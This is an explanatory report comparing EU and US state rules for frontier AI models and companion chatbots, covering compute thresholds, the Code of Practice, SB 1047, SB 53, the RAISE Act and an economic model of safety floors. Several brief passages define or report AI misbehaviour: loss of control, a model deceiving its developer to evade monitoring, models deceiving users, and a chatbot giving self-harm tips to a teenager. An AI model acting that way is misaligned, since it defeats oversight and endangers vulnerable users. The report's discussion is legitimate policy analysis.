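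If training the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 2 × 10^25. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10^22 FLOP has used one six-thousandth of the original amount and remains a downstream provider. If the company used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would become the provider of a new model, which would automatically be in the top tier. The company's documentation, copyright policy and training summary would need to cover only the modification, but it would owe the Article 55 duties for the modified model.

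If a company cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the guidelines replace the limit for a top-tier model with a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model in the example is therefore a provider only if it doesn't know the original figure. Developers that keep the figure secret can thus leave their customers with a provider's legal duties.

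The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the test, which it calls primarily forward-looking. It justifies the test by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

But computation is a poor measure of how a modification affects safety. Training a model to answer questions it used to refuse may take very little of it. Such a change might still meet the underlying test, because the one-third figure is only indicative. The European Commission gives little warning of this in its FAQ, which states that companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed one third.

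Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API, where the customer supplies the data and the weights stay on the developer's servers. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. If so, the developer could be responsible for fine-tuning done through its API, but not for changes that others make to weights anyone can download.

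### The Code of Practice and its four risks

Article 55 does not specify how to evaluate a model or how much risk is too much. Those details are in a voluntary code of practice, which 13 independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all GPAI providers, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for those in the top tier. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for these providers.

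A company that signs the chapter writes a framework explaining how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. Before it places a model on the market, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses them with tests and other evidence, and compares the results with its criteria. If the risks are too high, it must add safeguards and reassess the risks, and it may release the model only once they are acceptable. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. The company chooses its own criteria but has to justify them to the AI Office.

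Four risks are compulsory subjects for every signatory:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance on critical infrastructure.
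- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

A bad answer to the fifteen-year-old's question about paracetamol fits none of these. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health and risks from child sexual abuse material. A model that regularly encouraged distressed teenagers to harm themselves might therefore pose a systemic risk. But a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a much weaker model can also give dangerous advice about tablets, so a developer could reasonably conclude that the problem falls under some other law.

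The duty to report incidents covers harm on a more individual scale. A signatory has 10 days to report a death in which its model was directly or indirectly involved, and 15 days to report serious harm to somebody's mental or physical health. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Each period starts when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement. The developer may have the conversation on record if the fifteen-year-old was using its own chatbot, but it may depend on the app company to tell it about the incident if they were using the homework app.

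Signatories to the Code promise to look for incidents in press and police reports, and to tell downstream companies how to report incidents. The Code can't require an app company that hasn't signed it to report them.

### How far the assessment covers the product

The safety chapter applies to models and "not AI systems", according to one of its recitals. The same recital states that a model's effects depend on its surroundings, so the assessment should consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the system's design, the software into which companies may integrate the model, and the computing power available when it runs.

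This is fairly demanding for the developer's own products. If a signatory offers a chatbot or a search feature built on its own model, its monitoring after release must cover the model as part of that product. The signatory must also give the AI Office the model's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins) and describe the model's actual and expected uses.

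The Code requires less information about products that other companies build. The developer must explain its assumptions about how those companies will use and integrate the model. On request, it must describe actual integrations in detail, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". This limit is realistic for an API with thousands of customers, but it also reduces what a developer must report when it knows little about its customers.

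Testing only the best-protected version of a model is not enough under the chapter. The chapter defines a model to include versions with different tools and safeguards, and the assessment must consider the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. This matters because a model's behaviour can differ greatly between channels, as Kirgis and colleagues found with ChatGPT-4o.

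The Code lists the number of users among the possible sources of systemic risk, and it includes people who use the model inside another company's product. The children using the homework app are therefore relevant to the developer's risk assessment under the Code, even though they do not count towards its user total under the DSA.

Offering a model in a new way can also require a new assessment. Signatories must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case that its risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include a material change in how people use the model or integrate it into products, and the model gaining access to additional tools. Moving a chatbot's model into a search engine with hundreds of millions of users might well meet this test, but the developer is the first to judge whether it does. If the developer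 deliberately changes the model itself in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

One commitment, to protect a model's weights from theft, ends once the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Publication makes this protection unnecessary because anyone can then download the weights. The decision to publish is still subject to the rest of the chapter, so a developer should not release the weights if that would make the risks unacceptable.

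### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, according to Euronews (2025), including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The European Commission also lists Anthropic as a signatory. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported in advance. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code would hold back innovation, and it accused Europe of taking the wrong approach to AI.

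Meta must still comply with the Act despite refusing to sign the Code. A company that hasn't signed must show compliance in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what it does. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that signs only some chapters, as xAI did, gets these advantages only for those chapters.

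Signing the Code doesn't prove that a company complies with the AI Act. The experts wrote in the Code that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation amending the Act, confirmed this in July 2026. Its recital 41 states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Under such a presumption, the authorities would start by assuming that a company following the Code complies with the Act. The Code cannot create this presumption, although technical standards that the EU has formally adopted can.

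For the same reason, the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would have given the code general validity across the EU. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. It can no longer use approval to extend the Code to companies that declined to sign, such as Meta.

The Omnibus did not amend Articles 51 to 55, and the Commission has apparently not revised its guidelines or the Code. Its online advice to developers, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, still relies on the July 2025 versions of both.

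### The lighter duties for AI systems

The Act's rules for systems depend mainly on what a system is for. The European Commission's answers to common questions cite an estimate, made while the Act was being prepared, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. A general chatbot is in the next group up, where the main duty is transparency.

Under Article 50, the provider of a chatbot must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to introduce the marking. Each provider is responsible for its own system, so OpenAI has these duties for ChatGPT and the app company has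 them for the homework app, even if both use the same model.

High-risk systems are subject to much heavier duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas, one of which is education. An app that explains fractions to pupils would probably not be high-risk, but one that a school used to grade pupils would be. The duties for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the Omnibus moved the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A chatbot that a developer offers for general use, with no particular purpose, can often stay outside the high-risk category.

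Article 5 bans some practices whatever the system is for, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, such as their age. In 2026 the Omnibus added a ban on generating sexual images of real people without their consent. A chatbot that took advantage of a distressed teenager could fall under the first two bans, but a careless answer about paracetamol probably would not. Article 50 would still require the app company to make clear that a machine is answering, but not to check the user's age or offer a helpline.

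## 2024 to 2025: the argument over regulating the model, the use or the company

The AI Act puts heavy duties on the most powerful models and light ones on most products. In 2024 California came close to enacting a law that regulated only models. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, passed the State Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, but objected to basing the duties on a model's size and cost.

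### SB 1047 and the veto

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), in AGORA's text, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. The developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training began, protect the model against unauthorised access and be able to shut it down completely. From 2026 it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

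These duties extended to copies of the model, including any copy "combined with other software". A developer would therefore have owed them whether it put the model in its own chatbot, supplied it to a search company or sold it through an API. The company behind the homework app would have owed none of them unless it fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. It would then have become a developer itself. (The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act instead set this limit as a share of the original computation.)

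Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the bill's opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the law could give the public "a false sense of security". This objection concerns how the bill chose which models to cover, and a better test of what a model can do would answer it. Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a company used a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Adjusting the threshold would not answer this second objection, because it concerns how a system is used.

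A general-purpose model that corrects spelling in one app may be able to help plan a cyberattack in another, which weakens the remark about basic functions. But the bill would not have protected the fifteen-year-old who asks about paracetamol, because a bad answer to one child falls far short of a critical harm.

### The case for regulating the model

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state and international rules for frontier AI. It finds that the rules mostly agree on methods, such as risk assessment and publishing safety policies, but differ on what to govern.

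The main argument for regulating the model is that one company can fix a problem once. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, appeal to the "least-cost avoider" principle from the economics of law, which places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If a model tends to write insecure code, its developer can usually prevent the harm most cheaply, since the companies downstream often don't know how the model works. Some dangers also arise in training and are hard to detect afterwards. For example, an app company would struggle to tell whether a model had learned to deceive users.

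Another argument was practical. Training a frontier model took so much hardware that regulators could see who was doing it. They could also roughly predict the model's performance from "scaling laws", which relate performance to the resources used in training. Caputo (2025) describes this advantage but warns that it seemed to be ending.

The reason was a change in how models improve. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that does better on many tasks when it has more computing time to answer. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's training-computation threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) use this example to argue that training computation is becoming a poor guide to risk. They also ask whether the total should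 include the computation used to generate synthetic training data or a failed run that the developer restarted, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release.

The Commission's guidelines answered some of these questions for the EU in July 2025. American states could answer them differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not in another. Companies could also exploit unclear rules to stay just below a threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven accounting principles to make this harder without discouraging developers from spending on safety.

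A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities.

### The case for regulating the use

Rules about use can take account of facts that a model's developer doesn't know. Hacker and Holweg describe an assistant that looks up maintenance instructions in a factory's documents. The documents are out of date, and a worker gets hurt. The evaluations that the AI Act requires for top-tier models would probably miss the error, because they would often check the answers against those same documents. The company that chose the documents is the one that can prevent the accident. Similarly, a good answer to the question about paracetamol depends on who is asking.

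Supporters of this approach also say that it leaves researchers free to train and study models without a licence or a long list of technical standards. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the total burden would be lighter. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for systems that could materially affect a person's access to jobs, banking, insurance and other services. The bill's definition of a decision also covered small steps leading up to one, so a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

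This defect comes from a vague definition of use, and a narrower rule, such as a duty to check ages in companion chatbots, would not have it. A more serious difficulty with regulating use is that some dangers involve no lawful use to regulate. Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon will not comply with a duty to file an impact assessment. A duty on the people who use a model also makes little sense if the model is deceiving them.

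### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the developer as a whole. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave the duties open. These could range from disclosing the company's tests and any dangerous abilities it found to supervision like that of a nuclear power plant.

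Supporters of regulating the company compare AI developers with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, so American law regulates many financial firms themselves, not just their products. An AI developer might fail to vet its staff, let a rival state steal an important algorithm or use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Rules about the properties of individual models would miss many of these risks.

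A company-level duty also avoids the question of when a changed model becomes a new one. The developer would report at regular intervals on everything it trains, stores or offers, and would report major decisions in between, whatever it called them. This would suit a model offered through three channels, because the developer could not escape the duty by moving the model from its chatbot to its API.

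But a company could try to avoid the rule by dividing itself. Suppose a parent company spreads $1.2 billion of research equally over three subsidiaries, so that each spends $400 million. The sample wording applies to an "individual or entity", so it might cover none of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for instance through the "common control" tests in banking law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a trick would be obvious. This is convincing for crude cases, and a legislature could write the whole corporate group into the definition. Deciding whose spending counts would be harder when a cloud company supplies computing power to a developer in return for shares.

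Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that, if dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, companies far below the $1 billion threshold will have them too. They think rules for the largest developers would still be necessary then, but admit they have no very good answer for smaller companies. Their trigger would also miss a search or app company that only uses other people's models. They accept some rules about models and uses alongside their own, and suggest mixed triggers, such as covering the whole company once it has trained one model with more than 10^26 FLOP. California adopted a law of roughly this kind, SB 53, later in 2025.

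### How a weak rule for app companies can backfire

A duty on one company can change what another company does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a game between a regulator, a general-purpose producer that develops the model, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular field, as the homework app company does. The game runs as follows:

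1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, called a floor, for the producer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The producer chooses how much performance and safety to build into the model, or walks away.
4. The specialist sees the result and adds performance, safety or both, or walks away. It cannot reduce what the producer built.
5. The companies divide the revenue, which rises with the product's final performance and safety. If either walked away, both get nothing.

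The effect is easiest to see in a version with safety only. Call the producer's level of safety *b₀*, the final level *b₁* and the producer's share of the revenue *s*. The profits are:

- producer: *s r b₁ − c₀ b₀²*
- specialist: *(1 − s) r b₁ − c₁ (b₁ − b₀)²*

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c₀* and *c₁* set the two companies' costs. Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last.

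Laufer and colleagues work through a case in which *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* all equal 1. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, the specialist adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue, which happens at 0.25. The producer also stops at 0.25, so final safety is 0.5 and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.49 that applies only to the specialist. The product was already safer than that, but the producer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even if the producer invests nothing. By investing nothing, the producer saves its whole cost of 0.0625, while its revenue falls only from 0.25 to 0.245. The specialist has to supply all the safety itself and earns 0.245 − 0.2401 = 0.0049, just enough to keep it from withdrawing. Final safety drops to 0.49. Without the floor, the producer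 would not have tried this, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25 and the producer's profit would have fallen to 0.125.

The same formulas give these results for other floors, still with an equal split:

| Floor | Producer's safety | Final safety | Producer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.0456 |
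| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 for the producer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 for the producer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.49 lowers safety only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49, but a floor of 0.38 lowers it by almost a quarter. In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than it would be without regulation. A lower floor has no effect, and a floor of 0.5 or more cannot reduce safety.

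In the paper's own calculation, the companies know about the floor when they bargain, and they choose the revenue split that maximises their combined profit. The producer then takes about 88% of the revenue and brings safety to 0.245, and the specialist makes no profit. Final safety is again 0.49.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in every safety-only game with costs of this form, some weak floor on the specialist makes the product less safe, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue. They find the same effect in simulations that include performance. In one example with three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone made the product less safe in two of the three fields.

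Floors on both companies can work much better. In the last row of the table, the product is twice as safe as with no regulation, and both companies earn more. A private promise could not secure this result, because the specialist would gain by cutting back once the producer had invested, but the law makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

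How far does this apply to real models? The result depends on several assumptions:

- **One company's safety can replace the other's.** This is roughly true of filters. It is much less true of dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, which an app company cannot remove. If the specialist can't make up the shortfall, the producer has less to gain by leaving the work to it.
- **Customers pay for safety.** If they don't, neither company invests in it without a rule, and a floor can only help.
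- **The specialist is certain to comply.** A producer that expected weak enforcement could not count on the specialist to reach the floor.
- **The floor affects a large part of the producer's business.** A frontier developer sells to thousands of companies in many fields. A weak rule for homework apps alone would hardly change its plans.

The model contains no data on how AI companies behave. It is a good reason to be wary of a law that sets low standards for apps and none for developers, but not to avoid duties for apps where developers already have their own, as they do under the AI Act. A regulator would also struggle to tell whether a minimum standard was weak in the relevant sense, because it would need to know how safe the product would have been without one.

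### Rules for companies that modify a model

Real specialists can make a model more dangerous, whereas those in the game only make it safer. For example, a developer might train its model to refuse questions about acquiring chemical weapons, and another company might remove those refusals by fine-tuning the model, on purpose or by accident. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) sets out three ways of dealing with this. It defines downstream developers as anyone who modifies somebody else's model, whether by fine-tuning it or by building software around it that extends what it can do.

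A government could regulate these companies directly, for example by making them test a modified model for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. This puts the duty on whoever made the change. But there are many of them, from individuals to large corporations, and some know too little about the underlying model to test it properly. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit any duties to the companies likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level, though these are difficult to identify in advance.

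A law could instead require the original developer to guard against harmful modifications, for instance by restricting what customers may change. That keeps the number of regulated companies small. However, the developer can't foresee every modification, and it may protect itself by forbidding useful ones. Its control also depends on how it offers the model. If customers fine-tune the model through the developer's API, the developer can inspect the training data and refuse a request, but it can't do either once people have downloaded the weights.

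The lightest option is voluntary guidance and a clearer account of how ordinary liability law applies. This places little burden on anyone, but it may not be enough, and a company that deliberately removes safeguards is unlikely to follow guidance.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance to original developers and the downstream developers who modify their models, and covering modification risks in any rules for the original developers. They would add targeted duties for downstream developers only where those measures leave too much risk. This order is sensible, but it relies on regulators noticing the remaining risk before it causes serious harm.

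### Sharing compliance

Hacker and Holweg propose dividing the work more systematically, an approach they call federated compliance. They argue that the AI Act's computation test can miss dangerous modifications, including some that involve no training, such as connecting a model to new documents.

The proposal would keep the computation test but add "consequence scanning", a structured look at who could be harmed and how. A company that failed either test would have model-level duties. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally pass, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files or fine-tuning it on hate speech probably would not.

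A company that modifies a model currently either becomes a provider or has no duties for the model. Hacker and Holweg recommend intermediate duties. A company that made a substantial modification would have to assess the risks before release, in proportion to the change. A company that made a minor modification would only have to do an internal analysis and keep records, and would remain liable for harm under ordinary law.

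To decide who is responsible for a fault, the companies would run the same tests on the original and the modified model. Suppose an insurance chatbot discriminates against some customers. If the original model does so too, its developer is responsible; otherwise, the company that modified it is. Developers could deposit unmodified copies of their models in a voluntary reference repository for this comparison. Under a new law, a court could presume that a developer that had not deposited a copy was at fault unless the developer showed otherwise.

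The comparison works best when one company clearly caused the problem. A weakness in the original model may appear only with a particular set of instructions, so a general test would miss it. The repository would also hold the weights of many valuable models in one place, which makes it a target for thieves and is hard to reconcile with the developers' duty to protect those weights. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that the full procedure could be prohibitive for small companies, and propose a shorter version with templates for them.

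The company that modifies the model would also carry out its own consequence scan, and it would have a clear interest in finding no major risk. Hacker and Holweg expect companies to arrange their roles and contracts to avoid becoming providers, and say that they should. In their view, putting its own name on somebody else's model should make a company the provider, but using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" should not.

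## 2025 to 2026: US states regulate developers and chatbots in separate laws

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a law for companies that train frontier models. Two weeks later, on 13 October 2025, he signed SB 243, a law for companies that offer companion chatbots. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version, much closer to SB 53, in March 2026. Several other states then passed chatbot laws.

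A developer that runs its own chatbot may have duties under both kinds of law. If it only sells API access, it will usually have only a developer's duties, and its customers only those of chatbot operators.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other material changes after the original training run. This threshold is ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

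New York's amended RAISE Act uses almost the same definitions as California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two statutes, lists what New York dropped to match California: the ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the required yearly outside audit, and the coverage of models distilled from a frontier model. A small model that imitates a frontier model is therefore outside both laws if its own training stays below 10^26 operations, however capable it is. In the EU, the Commission could still place such a model in the top tier.

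The revenue test counts everything the corporate group earns, not just its income from AI. A company can't avoid the test by splitting into subsidiaries, because affiliates include all companies under common control. But a new laboratory with billions from investors and few customers is not a large developer.

The computation test can also leave a frontier model without a frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and another company trains it further with 4 × 10^25. The result took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used enough computation to pass the threshold, and neither company has. A court could close the gap by counting the original training run toward the second company's total. But the homework app's owner would then become a frontier developer by fine-tuning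 a frontier model, even with a trivial amount of computation. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

### What developers must publish and report

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Neither state prescribes how much risk is acceptable. The developer must comply with its own framework, which makes its promises enforceable but also gives it a reason to promise little.

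A "catastrophic risk" exists only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in property losses. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a person closely directs might not qualify, even if the model did most of the work. Harm to a fifteen-year-old who asked about paracetamol would not qualify, even if it happened in a hundred separate cases.

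Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

Every frontier developer must also report "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

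The main differences between the states concern supervision:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows of the incident or has facts that support a reasonable belief in it |
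| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement at least every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets the new office write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could therefore fill some gaps without new legislation, a power that California's agency lacks.

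In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table, and only large developers can incur them. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but neither statute sets a penalty for failing to do so. The penalties for large developers are modest. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, whereas the DSA's maximum fine of 6% of revenue would be $30 million.

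### A new product built on a released model

In both states, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it lets an outsider use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Putting the model in a chatbot, adding it to a search engine and selling it through an API therefore all count as deployment. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count.

Suppose a developer has released a model in its chatbot and published the transparency report. Six months later, it uses the same model in a companion app for teenagers. This is a further deployment, but the developer must publish a new report only for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the weights are the same, new instructions and filters probably don't create a modified version, though this is arguable because the statutes define an AI model as a kind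 of "system". The statutes leave it to the developer to explain in its framework which modifications are substantial.

The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model, so it could still require a review before each new product. If a large developer promises this review and then skips it, it has broken its own framework and can face a penalty. A developer that promises a review only for new models can't be penalized this way for releasing a new product built on an existing model without one.

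The original report might also become out of date, since it lists the model's intended uses and companionship may not have been one of them. Neither statute expressly requires an update in that case. The ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, not intended uses generally. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter here, because a material change in how people use a model can require a signatory to revisit its assessment.

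A developer's duties under SB 53 stay the same when it moves its model from one channel to another, so the move gives it no advantage under that law. But the state may not find out when a model first offered through a specialist API reaches millions of teenagers.

### California's law on companion chatbots

SB 243 regulates operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, regardless of who trained the model. The text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user’s social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The law has no threshold for computation, revenue or users.

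Three kinds of product are exempt:

- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, a business's operations, internal research or technical assistance
- video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response.

This probably covers ChatGPT, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and many people use ChatGPT for much more than office work. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns of continuing uncertainty about general-purpose products. An AI summary above a list of search results is probably outside the law, since it doesn't maintain a relationship. A search engine's conversational mode with a memory of earlier chats is less clear-cut.

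The homework app may or may not count as a companion. If it only explains material that pupils upload, it may qualify for the exemption for "productivity and analysis related to source information". If it remembers the fifteen-year-old, asks about their day and encourages them to come back, it looks more like a companion, even though the company sells it as a tutor.

An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It may let the chatbot talk to users only if it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish details of the protocol and, from 1 July 2027, report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these referrals it made.

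An operator has further duties if it knows that a user is a minor. It must tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. An operator that never asks users' ages may avoid learning which users are minors, but it must still warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

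The suicide protocol may not cover the question about paracetamol. The operator must refer the fifteen-year-old to help if they write that they want to die. But a question about how many tablets they can take in a day doesn't express suicidal thoughts, and the law doesn't clearly require the operator to infer them from earlier messages.

Anyone injured because an operator broke these rules can sue for a court order, legal fees and damages of either their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Under SB 53, an injured person would have to wait for the attorney general to act.

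California strengthened these rules on 10 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1119. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. The law limits minors' time with chatbots and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the operator must alert the parents. OpenAI supported the bill.

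An earlier version, summarised by CalMatters, would have removed the requirement that the operator know a user is a minor. It would also have required operators, from July 2027, to complete a child-safety risk assessment before offering a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. A rule like this applies to the product, so the companion app in the earlier example would need an assessment even though SB 53 requires no new report on its model.

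### Chatbot laws in other states

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists nine states besides California and New York with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Hawaii's legislature had sent a bill to the governor, and Arizona's governor had vetoed one. The laws all require reminders that the user is talking to AI and a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the procedure to threats against other people, and Georgia and Washington extend it to eating disorders.

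Oregon and Washington probably matter most to developers, because their laws go well beyond disclosure and let individuals sue. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* compares them with SB 243 as California first enacted it:

| | California, SB 243 | Oregon, SB 1546 | Washington, HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Test for a companion chatbot | What it can do | How it actually behaves | What it can do |
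| Trigger for minors' protections | Operator knows the user's age | Operator knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor | Operator knows, or the product is directed to children |
| Regular reminders | Every three hours for minors | Every three hours for minors | Every three hours for adults, hourly for minors |
| Limits on prolonging minors' use | None | Mainly rewards that encourage use | Broad, including excessive praise and discouraging breaks |
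| Fixed minimum damages | $1,000 per violation | $1,000 per violation | None |

The differences could lead to different results for the homework app. In Oregon, the result would depend on whether the app remembers pupils, starts emotional conversations and keeps up a personal dialogue. Washington exempts narrowly tailored educational tools, but not if they offer open-ended companionship. Washington's design restrictions are also hard to apply. It is unclear whether a tutor that praises every correct answer is giving "excessive praise", and a reminder to finish an exercise encourages the pupil to return.

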